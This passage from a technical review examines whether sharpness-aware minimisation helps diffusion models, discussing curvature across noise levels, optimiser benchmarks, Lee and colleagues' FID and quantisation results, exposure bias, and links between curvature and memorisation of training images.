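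SAM may discourage memorisation. In the two-pixel example at $\sigma=0.3$, the memorising function has a slope of 11 at zero, while the best denoiser for the population has a slope of 0.92 everywhere. If a network needs large or finely adjusted weights to produce such steep steps, its minimum will probably be sharp as well, and SAM would penalise it. This is only plausible, because the bound linking flatness in the parameters to input sensitivity depends on the size of the first-layer weights.

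For gradient penalties, the argument can also go the other way, because the penalty depends on the errors as well as on $J$, and memorisation reduces the errors at low noise. In the example, the squared error falls by a factor of about 60, so the penalty could fall even if the curvature rose 50-fold. SAM had a similar problem with overconfidence in language models. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger in a real diffusion model.

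### One network serves every noise level

A classifier has a single task, while a diffusion model shares its parameters between many denoising tasks of differing difficulty. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solved the training dynamics of a linear denoiser exactly, with separate weights for each noise level. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the data has variance $\lambda$ in some direction, the loss has curvature $2(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ with respect to the weights that act on that direction, and those weights converge at a rate proportional to $\lambda+\sigma^2$. In photographs, coarse structure has higher variance than fine detail, so at a given noise level the weights for coarse structure converge faster.

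With the usual rescaling and noise prediction, the same calculation gives a curvature of $2(q\lambda+1-q)$ and a minimum loss of $q\lambda/(q\lambda+1-q)$ for the noise component in that direction. The table compares a coarse direction with a fine one.

| Signal share $q$ | Curvature, $\lambda=1$ | Floor, $\lambda=1$ | Curvature, $\lambda=0.01$ | Floor, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (low noise) | 2 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
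| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 (high noise) | 2 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.0001 |

Rescaling keeps the curvature the same at every noise level for the coarse direction, but for the fine direction the curvature is about 50 times higher at the noisiest level than at the cleanest. If the levels share weights, a sharpness measure averaged over noise levels mostly reflects the noisy levels for the fine-direction weights. But the sampler determines fine detail at the clean levels, where moving these weights hardly changes the loss. Lowering the average sharpness could therefore leave the rendering of detail almost unaffected.

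A linear model is only a rough guide to real networks. Wang and Pehlevan found that a deep network built from fully connected layers learned high-variance directions first, as the theory predicts. But convolutional U-Nets, a common architecture for diffusion models, learned many directions almost at once.

SAM's perturbation also depends on how large the gradients are at each noise level. In the linear model, the gradient variance at the optimum is $4q\lambda$, which is highest at low noise. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, found the opposite in a diffusion model trained on 10,000 artworks, where gradients tended to be largest at the noisier levels. The pattern was similar across images and throughout training. They were estimating which training images most influenced an output, and the noise level badly distorted their results. When they took 500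 images with almost no estimated influence and recalculated each one's influence at the noise level where its gradient was largest, the images moved an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000.

The same imbalance would affect SAM. Suppose a quarter of the examples in a batch have gradients three times as long as the rest. If all the gradients point in unrelated directions, that quarter accounts for 75% of the squared length of the batch gradient. The perturbation is close to the worst case for those examples but may be nearly random for the others. Grouping examples by noise level and computing a perturbation for each group would avoid this. Each level would still get a perturbation of the same length, though, and nothing in the table suggests that one radius suits them all.

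### Regularisation that is already there

SAM did less for classifiers that already had strong regularisation. Diffusion training also has several sources of regularisation, and the most basic is the noise itself. For a linear denoiser with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$, Wang and Pehlevan rewrite the loss at noise level $\sigma$ as

$$\mathbb E\lVert Wx_0+b-x_0\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2,$$

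where $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This is ordinary reconstruction of clean images with weight decay of strength $\sigma^2$. In a linear model, $W$ is also the derivative of the output with respect to the input, so the noise directly penalises input sensitivity. SAM at best does this indirectly, through the parameters.

Farghly and colleagues identify further sources by asking how much the learned score changes if one training image is replaced by another. If the root-mean-square change at noised versions of the new image is at most $s$, the square roots of the expected training and population losses differ by at most $s$. They bound $s$ in three settings:

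- **Leaving out the lowest noise levels.** Training and sampling usually stop slightly short of zero noise. This makes even a full minimisation of the loss over a given class of networks stable, but the bound gets rapidly worse as the cut-off approaches zero.
- **Taking coarse sampling steps.** A sampler with large steps never uses the score at the very lowest noise levels, where it depends most on individual images. Larger steps improve this part of the bound but make the sampler less accurate.
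- **Training with noisy gradients.** Their analysis of SGD includes weight decay and gradient clipping. The random choice of noise and noise level makes gradients much more variable than in supervised learning. When they modelled this variation as Gaussian noise, they obtained a bound that does not grow with the number of training steps.

These are upper limits under simplifying assumptions, so they identify what can help without measuring how much it does in practice.

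The gradient noise may also favour flat solutions. SGD's implicit penalty on the variance of batch gradients stays positive at the optimum of a diffusion model. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, Ding, Quan and Tu (2026) derived a positive relation between gradient noise and curvature that does not depend on the architecture. They measured both in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, using subsets of about 1,000 parameters, and found stronger noise in directions of higher curvature. Across the whole network the two were roughly proportional, as in the relation $\mathrm{Tr}(V)=2v\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, but within single layers the noise rose more slowly than the curvature.

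Ding and colleagues conclude that this noise can push training towards flatter solutions that generalise better. Their measurements support the relation, but they did not vary the noise to see whether flatness or generalisation changed. They also trained their model with Adam, and the SGD analysis does not directly apply to Adam. If they are right, SAM has less to add to diffusion training, because ordinary training already does part of what SAM would do.

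In the one-parameter model, EMA would average out most of the extra fluctuation that SAM causes around the optimum, hiding one of SAM's drawbacks. But EMA also improves results a lot on its own, which leaves less for SAM to gain.

Not every recipe relies on all of these. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) tuned seven optimisers for a diffusion model of 64-by-64-pixel celebrity faces. The selected AdamW settings had a weight decay of just 0.01 and no clipping. That run still used noising and EMA, and gradient noise was still present.

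### Lower loss does not guarantee better images

The same benchmark shows that the denoising loss may be a poor guide to sample quality. Bolatov and colleagues gave each optimiser 50 tuning trials at a fifth of the full training length. They then trained each optimiser's best configuration for 100,000 steps with three random seeds, and sampled with EMA parameters. They did not test SAM. The table gives the mean FID and its standard deviation across seeds.

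| Optimiser | How it differs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MARS-M | Muon with a correction for gradient noise | 6.3 ± 0.6 |
| AdamW | The usual choice | 6.9 ± 0.7 |
| Muon | Equalises the strengths of a matrix update's directions | 8.6 ± 1.0 |
| SOAP | Adam in rotated coordinates | 10.5 ± 1.4 |
| Lion | Uses only the sign of each update | 11.5 ± 3.4 |
| MARS | AdamW with a correction for gradient noise | 12.0 ± 1.7 |
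| Schedule-Free AdamW | Averages parameters instead of lowering the learning rate | 15.3 ± 1.5 |

The denoising loss on held-out images differed by only 1.8% between the best and worst optimisers. The rank correlation between loss and FID was −0.14: the two measures put 9 of the 21 pairs of optimisers in the same order and 12 in the opposite order. SOAP had the lowest loss but came fourth on FID. Schedule-Free AdamW was third on loss and last on FID.

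With seven optimisers, a correlation of −0.14 is hardly different from zero, so lower loss didn't predict better images, but it didn't make them worse either. The ranking is also provisional, because the searches for Muon and MARS-M ended at the edge of the values tried, and wider searches might improve both. Still, most of the FID differences were much larger than the variation between seeds. A test on small molecules with a different kind of diffusion model gave a similar result, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between the likelihood-based loss and a molecular version of FID.

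A small difference in denoising loss can matter partly because the loss has a floor that no model can get below. If the floor made up 97% of the best optimiser's loss, a loss 1.8% higher would be 60% further above the floor. Bolatov and colleagues did not estimate the floor, so the true figure is unknown, but comparing diffusion models by percentage differences in raw loss is misleading.

Errors at different noise levels also affect the images differently. Xu and colleagues compared several standard diffusion models on CIFAR-10 by how far each one's loss lay above the floor. Models with better FIDs tended to have a larger excess around the critical noise level, where the floor starts to rise, and a smaller excess at lower noise levels. They suggest that a model gains by accepting a worse fit near the critical level to get a better fit below it. The comparison involved only a handful of models,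 but a training schedule based on it lowered the FID on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images from 3.06 to 2.29 for one type of model and from 2.44 to 2.25 for another.

SAM could shift training effort between noise levels, because its perturbation mostly reflects the levels with the largest gradients. It might then improve FID without making the model generalise better, or worsen FID without raising the average loss. Measuring the loss separately at each noise level would help distinguish these effects.

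The variation between seeds limits how small an effect a test can detect. If three runs with SAM were compared with three without, and both groups had AdamW's standard deviation of 0.7, their averages would have to differ by about 1.6 FID points to be significant at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance of a significant result, SAM's true effect would have to be about 2.1 points, roughly 30% of AdamW's score.

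## Sharpness-aware training of diffusion models

Lee and colleagues trained diffusion models with and without SAM on three datasets of small images. In their newest results, SAM lowered FID in all six comparisons where both models used EMA. On CIFAR-10, it also made the model much more robust to quantisation. The size of the benefit is less clear, because each SAM model used twice as many gradient computations and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. Lee and colleagues also give a theory of why flatness should help, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

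### Turning a parameter change into a changed distribution

The theory estimates the score with a simplified network called a random-feature model:

$$s_\theta(x,t)=\frac1m\,\theta\,\phi\!\left(W^\top x+U^\top e_t\right).$$

The input $x$ has $d$ pixels, the vector $e_t$ encodes the noise level and $\phi$ is the activation function. Training adjusts only the matrix $\theta$, which combines $m$ features, while $W$ and $U$ stay fixed. The loss at each $x$ is the squared distance between $s_\theta$ and the true score, $\nabla\log p(x)$.

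Now add a perturbation $\delta$ to $\theta$. Lee and colleagues assume that the activation function passes its inputs through unchanged, as ReLU does when they are positive. The output then changes by $Ax+b$, where $A=\delta W^\top/m$ and $b=\delta U^\top e_t/m$. If $A$ is also symmetric, $Ax+b$ is the gradient of a quadratic function,

$$I(x)=\tfrac12x^\top Ax+b^\top x+C,$$

and the error of the perturbed network is

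$$s_{\theta+\delta}(x)-\nabla\log p(x)=s_\theta(x)-\nabla\log\!\big(e^{-I(x)}p(x)\big).$$

Perturbing the parameters therefore has the same effect on the error as keeping them fixed and replacing the distribution $p$ with $\hat p=e^{-I}p$. The constant $C$ makes the new density integrate to 1. For example, if a single pixel has a standard normal distribution and the perturbation adds $0.1x+0.2$ to the output, then $\hat p$ is a normal distribution with mean −0.18 and variance 0.91.

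Lee and colleagues call a minimum $\Delta$-flat if the loss keeps exactly its minimum value for every perturbation of length up to $\Delta$ and rises for some longer one. By the equation above, the loss of the unperturbed network then has the same value for every $\hat p$ that these perturbations produce. They define robustness in a similar way. A model has robustness radius $\mathcal E$ if its loss stays at the minimum for every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\mathcal E$ from $p$. (This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.) Their main theorem is

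$$\mathcal E\le\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\Delta}D(p\,\Vert\,\hat p).$$

If $p$ is a standard Gaussian and $\hat p$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the divergence is

$$D=\tfrac12\left[\log|\Sigma|-d+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1})+\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right],$$

which is about 0.02 in the one-pixel example. A larger $\Delta$ allows more distant distributions, so the right-hand side of the theorem grows. Lee and colleagues conclude that flatter minima are more robust.

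### Why the theorem is not a guarantee

The theorem gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, but a guarantee of robustness requires a lower bound. A model with $\mathcal E=0$, which tolerates no change in the distribution, also satisfies the inequality. Raising the upper bound therefore doesn't show that the model has become more robust. In the supplement to the conference paper, Lee and colleagues corrected the algebra of a closed-form version of the bound, but it is still an upper bound.

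A lower limit would be hard to prove this way, because parameter perturbations produce only a narrow family of distributions. In the one-pixel example, every $\hat p$ is Gaussian. Replacing 0.1% of the standard normal distribution with something non-Gaussian gives a distribution that is within a divergence of about 0.001 of the original but outside the family. The theorem gives no information about the loss for that distribution, however flat the minimum is.

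The simplified network also cannot meet the definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be constant up to a distance $\Delta$ from the minimum and then rise. The network's output is linear in $\theta$, so its loss is quadratic in $\theta$, and a quadratic function that is constant throughout a ball is constant everywhere. At best, the argument holds approximately for a loss that rises slowly.

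The assumption about the activation function is also restrictive. If every unit passes its input through unchanged, the network is a linear function of the image plus a constant. Such a network can match the score of a Gaussian distribution but not that of real photographs.

Finally, the theorem considers a change in the score that the network should predict at a given $x$, whereas exposure bias changes $x$, because the sampler feeds the network images that differ from those in training. The equation for the error holds at each fixed $x$, but the average loss can change when the inputs come from a different distribution.

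The theory, like the bound behind SAM, is therefore better read as motivation. The case for robustness to quantisation doesn't depend on the theory, because quantisation perturbs the parameters directly.

### A larger radius than expected

Lee and colleagues trained the ablated diffusion model (ADM), a U-Net, without class labels on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of 64-by-64-pixel images, LSUN Tower (towers) and FFHQ (faces). They trained the CIFAR-10 and LSUN models for 200,000 steps with Adam. For SAM, they tried radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

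They expected SAM to work much as it does for classifiers, but the usual settings had almost no visible effect on flatness. They concluded that diffusion models are already unusually flat, probably because they learn to remove many levels of noise, and that SAM needs much stronger settings to flatten them further. The training command in Lee and colleagues' released code uses a radius of 0.1.

That is twice the common default for classifiers, but Foret and colleagues' best values for CIFAR-100 were also mostly 0.1 or 0.2. It is also the largest value that Lee and colleagues tried, so a larger one might work better. The flatness of a diffusion model is hard to compare with that of a classifier, because their losses have different units and the effect of a given radius depends on the scale of the parameters.

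In diffusion models, SAM lowered the LPF measure, the average loss under random parameter noise, from 0.097 to 0.063 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.091 to 0.072 on LSUN Tower. EMA and SWA changed it by at most 0.002 on either dataset, with or without SAM.

The LPF measure includes the loss at the unperturbed weights, which can't reach zero for a denoising objective, so these figures may understate the change in flatness. If both CIFAR-10 models had a loss of 0.03 before perturbation, for instance, SAM would have cut the rise from 0.067 to 0.033, or by about half. In plots of loss against perturbation size, the SAM model's loss also rises more slowly, so SAM does seem to make diffusion models flatter.

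### Image quality

The table shows the FIDs from Lee and colleagues' project page, which has the newest version of their results. Input perturbation (IP), another training method, adds extra noise to the network's inputs. The column headings give the number of sampling steps.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 20 | LSUN, 20 | FFHQ, 20 | CIFAR-10, 100 | LSUN, 100 | FFHQ, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
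| Baseline (ADM) | 34.47 | 36.65 | 30.81 | 8.80 | 8.57 | 7.53 |
| EMA | 10.63 | 7.87 | 19.03 | 4.06 | 2.49 | 6.19 |
| SWA | 11.00 | 8.72 | 17.93 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 5.49 |
| IP | 20.11 | 25.77 | 15.03 | 7.23 | 7.00 | 13.55 |
| IP + EMA | 9.10 | 7.66 | 11.72 | 3.46 | 2.43 | 4.00 |
| IP + SWA | 9.04 | 8.55 | 12.99 | 3.07 | 2.34 | 3.54 |
| SAM | 9.01 | 16.02 | 11.59 | 3.83 | 4.79 | 5.29 |
| SAM + EMA | 7.00 | 6.66 | 11.41 | 3.18 | 2.30 | 5.04 |
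| SAM + SWA | 7.27 | 6.50 | 12.15 | 2.96 | 2.27 | 4.17 |

Since practitioners normally use EMA, the most relevant comparison is between EMA alone and SAM with EMA. Adding SAM lowered FID by 34% on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps and by 22% with 100. The reductions were 15% and 8% on LSUN, and 40% and 19% on FFHQ. SAM also helped in every setting when both models used SWA.

The project page heads the table "Standalone +SAM Achieves Better FID Scores." This is true relative to the baseline without averaging, but on LSUN, SAM alone did much worse than EMA alone, with an FID of 16.02 against 7.87 at 20 steps, and EMA adds almost no overhead. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues describe SAM with or without averaging as "comparable or better", which is more accurate for the combined methods than for SAM alone.

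The FFHQ results deserve particular caution because the SAM scores changed a lot between versions of the paper. In Lee and colleagues' first version, from March 2025, SAM with EMA had an FID of 21.48 at 20 steps, worse than the 19.03 for EMA alone. In the newest version, the FID for SAM with EMA is 11.41. SAM without averaging fell from 31.89 to 11.59, while the scores for the baseline, EMA and SWA stayed the same.

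Longer training might explain part of this. The first version trained the FFHQ models for 120,000 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues' code specifies 200,000. If the SAM models alone had the longer training, the new FFHQ comparison would be unfair. Without the FFHQ results, the evidence for better image quality comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and LSUN.

### Compute and chance

SAM computes two gradients per step, and the code runs SAM and ordinary training for the same number of steps, so the SAM models used about twice the compute. A fairer test, like the one Foret and colleagues ran on CIFAR, would also train the ordinary model with EMA for 400,000 steps. This might well improve on the FID of 10.63.

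Chance could also account for some of the differences, because the scores are reported without their spread over training seeds. In Bolatov and colleagues' benchmark, AdamW's FID had a standard deviation of 0.7 between seeds. If these models varied as much, a difference between two single runs would have to be about 1.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. Among the comparisons with EMA, only the 20-step results on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ differ by that much. The true variation may be smaller for the models with very low FIDs. All six comparisons favour SAM, which is encouraging, but the 20-step and 100-step scores for a dataset come from the same networks, so there are only three independent comparisons.

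The experiments don't show whether SAM improved generalisation in either sense that applies to diffusion models. Lee and colleagues did not report the denoising loss on held-out images or search the samples for copies of training images, which FID doesn't detect.

### A better average removes most of one gain

EMA has a setting of its own, which determines how much of the training path it averages over. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used post-hoc EMA, which lets the user choose this after training. It weights the parameters at time $\tau$ in proportion to $\tau^\gamma$:

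$$\hat\theta_\gamma(t)=\frac{\gamma+1}{t^{\gamma+1}}\int_0^t\tau^\gamma\,\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to recent parameters. With $\gamma=9$, for example, half the weight falls on the last 7% of training.

With 20 sampling steps, SAM lowered FID from 10.63 to 7.00 under ordinary EMA, but only from 6.58 to 6.50 under post-hoc EMA. Switching to post-hoc EMA without SAM therefore improved FID slightly more than adding SAM to ordinary EMA did.

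With 100 steps, SAM still changed the score from 7.39 to 5.46. However, both scores are worse than with ordinary EMA, so the chosen average probably suited 20 steps better. A fair trial of SAM should tune the average separately for each model and number of sampling steps.

The benefits of SAM and averaging also overlap in the main results. On CIFAR-10 with 20 steps, EMA alone lowered the baseline's FID by 23.8 points, SAM alone by 25.5, and the two together by only 27.5, which suggests that they correct mostly the same errors. This conflicts with the one-parameter model of the denoising loss, in which SAM increased the random fluctuations around the optimum and so should have made EMA more necessary. Either that effect is small in a real network or other effects of SAM outweigh it.

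A model also doesn't need to be flatter to have a good FID. On CIFAR-10 with 100 steps, input perturbation with SWA reached an FID of 3.07, slightly better than the 3.18 of SAM with EMA, even though it was less flat, with an LPF value of 0.102 compared with 0.063 for the SAM model.

### Exposure bias as a test of flatness

To measure exposure bias, Lee and colleagues gave the network real images with noise added, as in training, and recorded the norm of its noise prediction. They then compared this with the norm during sampling.

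Experiments in *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also with ADM on CIFAR-10, help explain what this length indicates. The network predicted more noise when an image was noisier than the noise level it was given, and less when the image was cleaner. During sampling, its predictions were larger than on real images with noise added, at every noise level, so the partly denoised images were probably noisier than the levels given to the network.

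The signal-to-noise ratio makes this more precise. A training image at level $t$ has a ratio of $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. Yu and colleagues derive a ratio of the following form for an image produced during sampling:

$$\frac{\kappa_t^2\,\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t+v_t},\qquad 0<\kappa_t\le1,\quad v_t\ge0.$$

The factor $\kappa_t$ accounts for lost signal. The network's best guess at the clean image is an average over many possible images, so it has less contrast than a real one. The term $v_t$ is extra noise from prediction errors. If $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, $\kappa_t=0.95$ and $v_t=0.01$, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.88. The derivation simplifies by assuming that the network's guess is a shrunken copy of the original image plus Gaussian noise.

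Lee and colleagues measured the excess length of the noise prediction during sampling. On CIFAR-10, it was 11.39 for their baseline model and 3.32 with SAM, while the true noise has a length of about 55. They found the same pattern on LSUN Tower. This fits the idea that a flatter model accumulates less error, and it could explain why SAM's gains were larger with 20 sampling steps than with 100.

Lee and colleagues' plots compare all the models with a single training curve, so SAM could also shrink the gap to that curve by making predictions smaller in general, even without less error building up. In the one-parameter model, for example, the noise prediction is $ax_t$, so lowering $a$ by 5% shortens every prediction by 5%, on real noised images as well as during sampling. Comparing each model with its own predictions on real noised images would rule this out.

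### Cheaper ways to reduce exposure bias

Input perturbation tackles exposure bias directly. Ning and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a small change to ordinary training. The network receives

$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\gamma\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is additional Gaussian noise, but still has to predict only $\epsilon$. Lee and colleagues used $\gamma=0.1$, which raises the variance of the noise by 1%. The network thereby learns to cope with inputs that are slightly noisier than their stated level, which is the kind of mismatch that Yu and colleagues found in sampling. In the one-parameter model with equal shares of signal and noise, the best coefficient $a$ falls by 0.5%.

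Input perturbation needs only one gradient per step. Compared with EMA alone, input perturbation with EMA improved FID in all six columns of the table. SAM with EMA did better than that in five of them, sometimes by a small margin, but did worse on FFHQ with 100 steps, where its FID was 5.04 and input perturbation's was 4.00. The pattern is the same with SWA in place of EMA. Because SAM takes about twice the compute, these results don't establish that it is the better choice. Combining the two methods might help, since they change different parts of training.

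Input perturbation did not consistently make the models flatter. It raised the LPF value from 0.097 to 0.103 on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 0.091 to 0.089 on LSUN. Lee and colleagues note in their final abstract that SAM flattens diffusion models more than input perturbation and averaging do, and the measurements support this. But since input perturbation improves images without consistently lowering the LPF value, a better FID after SAM is not by itself evidence that flatness caused the improvement.

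One can also correct exposure bias after training. After each sampling step, Yu and colleagues' method adjusts the partly denoised image using the difference between it and the network's current estimate of the clean image. A diffusion model forms coarse structure before fine detail, so the method corrects the two separately. It also varies the strength of these corrections during sampling. They report better images from several diffusion models, including the large text-to-image model FLUX, with negligible extra computation. The correction also improved models that already had another remedy for exposure bias.

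A simpler correction, epsilon scaling, divides each noise prediction by a number slightly above 1. Lee and colleagues built their code on an existing implementation of this method, but their published sampling command sets the number to exactly 1, which turns the correction off. An easy test would be to turn it on for both the ordinary and the SAM model. If SAM improves images mainly by reducing exposure bias, its advantage over the ordinary model should shrink.

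### Robustness to quantisation

Quantisation tests flatness more directly. Lee and colleagues scaled and rounded the trained parameters to 8-bit values, without further training. The rounding changes every parameter slightly, which should harm a flatter model less. The table shows FIDs on CIFAR-10 with 20 sampling steps, along with the LPF values. Some of the scores come from Lee and colleagues' supplement, which also includes 4-bit results. Dashes mark unreported values.

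| Training method | LPF | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ADM) | 0.097 | 34.47 | 48.02 | over 200 |
| IP | 0.103 | 20.11 | 22.16 | over 200 |
| EMA | 0.099 | 10.63 | 20.65 | – |
| Post-hoc EMA | 0.103 | 6.58 | 10.92 | 170.09 |
| SAM | 0.063 | 9.01 | 8.94 | 41.45 |
| SAM + EMA | 0.063 | 7.00 | 7.20 | – |
| SAM + post-hoc EMA | – | 6.50 | 8.67 | 46.08 |

At 8 bits, the FID of the EMA model almost doubled, while that of SAM with EMA rose by only 0.2. With 100 steps, the FID of EMA rose from 4.06 to 7.36, while that of SAM with EMA fell slightly, from 3.18 to 3.12. These differences are much larger than most of the differences in ordinary FID, and it is not obvious that extra training steps would produce them.

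The LPF value does not fully explain the 8-bit results, however. Input perturbation had one of the highest LPF values, yet its FID rose by only 2.1 points, about as much as with SAM and post-hoc EMA and far less than the baseline's 13.6 points. A network trained on slightly wrong inputs may also tolerate the errors that rounding introduces during sampling, even if its denoising loss is no flatter.

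Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the gaps between the available values 17 times as wide, so the squared rounding errors are about 289 times as large. The models differed more clearly at 4 bits. The two SAM models had FIDs between 41 and 47, while the three others with scores were at 170 or above. But an FID of 41 is worse than the unquantised baseline's, so SAM did not make simple 4-bit rounding usable.

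Smaller rounding errors, as well as flatness, could explain SAM's advantage. The gap between available values depends on the range of the parameters, so a few very large ones can make the rounding coarser for all the others. If SAM training produces fewer large parameters, the rounding errors would be smaller even with the same curvature. Measuring those errors, or adding random noise of the same size to every model, would separate the two effects. The SAM model's loss rises more slowly under random perturbations, which suggests that flatness accounts for at least part of the benefit.

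Watts and colleagues found a similar benefit in language models. Greater robustness to parameter changes is therefore the best-supported benefit of SAM for diffusion models. Its practical value is less certain, because quantisation methods designed for diffusion models might preserve an EMA model's quality without the extra computation of SAM training. Lee and colleagues did not test this, since they compared the models only under direct rounding.

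### Trials that are still missing

A topic search of the preprint server arXiv found no other trial of SAM in diffusion pretraining. The search did not separately cover replications, larger models or penalties on the parameter gradient, so it may have missed relevant work. Lee and colleagues' abstract in a 2026 listing from ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the same three datasets and no additional experiments. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning against a reward model, which is a different problem from learning the data distribution.

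The existing results come from one architecture and images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so it is still unknown whether SAM helps large text-to-image models, diffusion transformers or models trained on very few images. UNIST, the researchers' university, suggested in a press release that the approach could make training large models like ChatGPT more efficient, even with limited data. But the experiments tested neither large models nor small datasets, and SAM as the researchers used it about doubles the computation in each training step.

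Using SAM only near the end of training could avoid most of its extra computation. Zhou and colleagues did this successfully with image classifiers, and Watts and colleagues did so with language models. Testing it on diffusion models would be a natural next experiment, particularly if the aim is robustness to quantisation.

Gradient regularisation is closely related to what Lee and colleagues tested. Standard SAM is one setting of F-GR, but their experiments don't show whether it is a good setting for a denoising loss. Zhao and colleagues mixed the ordinary and perturbed gradients, and this did better than SAM on ImageNet. The same mixture would be easy to try in diffusion training, since SAM already computes both gradients.

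A comparison with double backpropagation would be more demanding, but it would show whether any benefit comes from the exact gradient penalty or from evaluating the loss a finite distance away. With either method, the best penalty strength for a classifier may be a poor guide for a diffusion model, because single-example gradients of the denoising loss stay large even at its optimum.

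## Curvature, gradient norms and the copying of training images

Lee and colleagues judged their SAM models mainly by FID, which doesn't detect copies of training images. Other researchers have measured copying directly and studied how it relates to curvature. None trained with SAM or penalised the norm of the parameter gradient, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods. They measured three kinds of curvature, only one of which SAM directly targets.

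### Three kinds of curvature

| Curvature | What varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter curvature, $\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta)$ | The network's parameters | How fast the training loss rises when the parameters change |
| Input loss curvature, $\nabla^2_x\,\ell(\theta;x)$ | The clean image | How the loss on an image bends when the image changes |
| Log-density curvature, $\nabla^2_x\log p_t(x)$ | The noisy image | How sharply the model's distribution peaks around an image |

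SAM and GR act on parameter curvature. The other two kinds, log-density curvature and input loss curvature, are larger in magnitude under memorisation in the example with two one-pixel training images, −1 and +1, and noise of standard deviation 0.3. At the image +1, the curvature of the log density is −11.1 for the memorising function and −0.92 for the best function for a standard normal population. If the network predicts the clean image, the input loss curvature there is about 2 for the memorising function and 0.014 for the population function. Parameter curvature has no fixed value for a given function, because rescaling a network's layers changes it without changing any output.

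For small images, a common test for copying compares a generated image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, count the image as a copy if the first distance is less than a chosen fraction of the second. The test needs no absolute distance threshold, but it can miss copies of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the two distances are then equal.

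### Large learning rates and steep scores

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, proved that a large learning rate can prevent a network from converging to the memorising function. They studied one-pixel images, a single low noise level and a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units. Let $\mu$ be the factor that scales the clean image and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The argument runs as follows:

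1. **The memorising score has abrupt changes in slope.** Its slope is
$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(-1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\right),$$
where $W$ is a training image drawn with the weights $w_i$ from the closed-form minimiser. Near a training image, one weight dominates and the variance is almost zero. Between two training images, the variance is large. In the two-pixel example, the slope is −11 at each training image but 112 halfway between them.
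2. **A network with very low loss needs abrupt changes too.** Adding up all the changes in its slope, with more weight on the middle of the data, gives a total of at least a constant times $1/\sigma^2$.
3. **Flatness limits these changes.** The same total is at most $m\lambda_{\max}/4$, plus terms that vanish as the training loss approaches zero. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian.
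4. **A large learning rate requires flatness.** With a learning rate of $\eta$, which they scale up by the width $m$, a step multiplies the distance from a minimum by $1-m\eta\lambda$ in a direction of curvature $\lambda$. Training can only settle if $\lambda_{\max}\le 2/(m\eta)$.

Together, these limit the total change in slope to about $1/(2\eta)$, which is too little for memorisation if $\eta$ is above a constant times $\sigma^2$. The constant depends on the number of training images and the distance between the closest two. The proof also works for gradient descent without sampling noise, so the effect comes from the learning rate itself.

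However, the guarantee is very weak. The minimum gap it guarantees between the loss and its lowest possible value depends on the largest weight the network may have. With the weight limit that Wu and colleagues suggest, this guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{20}$. The theorem therefore rules out exact convergence to the memorising function but allows networks that come extremely close to it. It also assumes that the network outputs the score directly. A noise prediction is smaller by a factor of $\sigma$, so the same reasoning would probably require a larger learning rate at low noise.

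The experiments are more persuasive. Wu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 20 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Larger learning rates left the loss further above its minimum and gave a smaller $\lambda_{\max}$. They trained for proportionally more epochs at smaller learning rates, so the difference was not just due to slower training. The pattern was the same with ten-dimensional data. In a full diffusion model trained on ten points in two dimensions, a learning rate of 0.05 produced samples close to the training points, while a rate of 2 produced more varied samples.

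At the large learning rate, the samples looked like draws from a single Gaussian fitted to the training points. This was correct because the training points came from a Gaussian, but a single Gaussian would seriously underfit photographs. Wu and colleagues note that their results don't guarantee better samples at larger learning rates.

The experiments varied the learning rate and only measured flatness, so on their own they don't show that flatness prevented the copying. The theory gives some reason to think it did, because the link between $\lambda_{\max}$ and changes in slope holds for any parameters, however training reached them. In this simple setting, SAM would therefore also keep the network away from the memorising function if it lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ far enough.

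### Less copying or slower training

A result on images seems to point the other way. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on small images of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. Reducing the learning rate lowered the share of generated images that were copies from 8.8% to 6.8%. But a lower learning rate also slows training, so the model may simply not have got as far towards memorisation.

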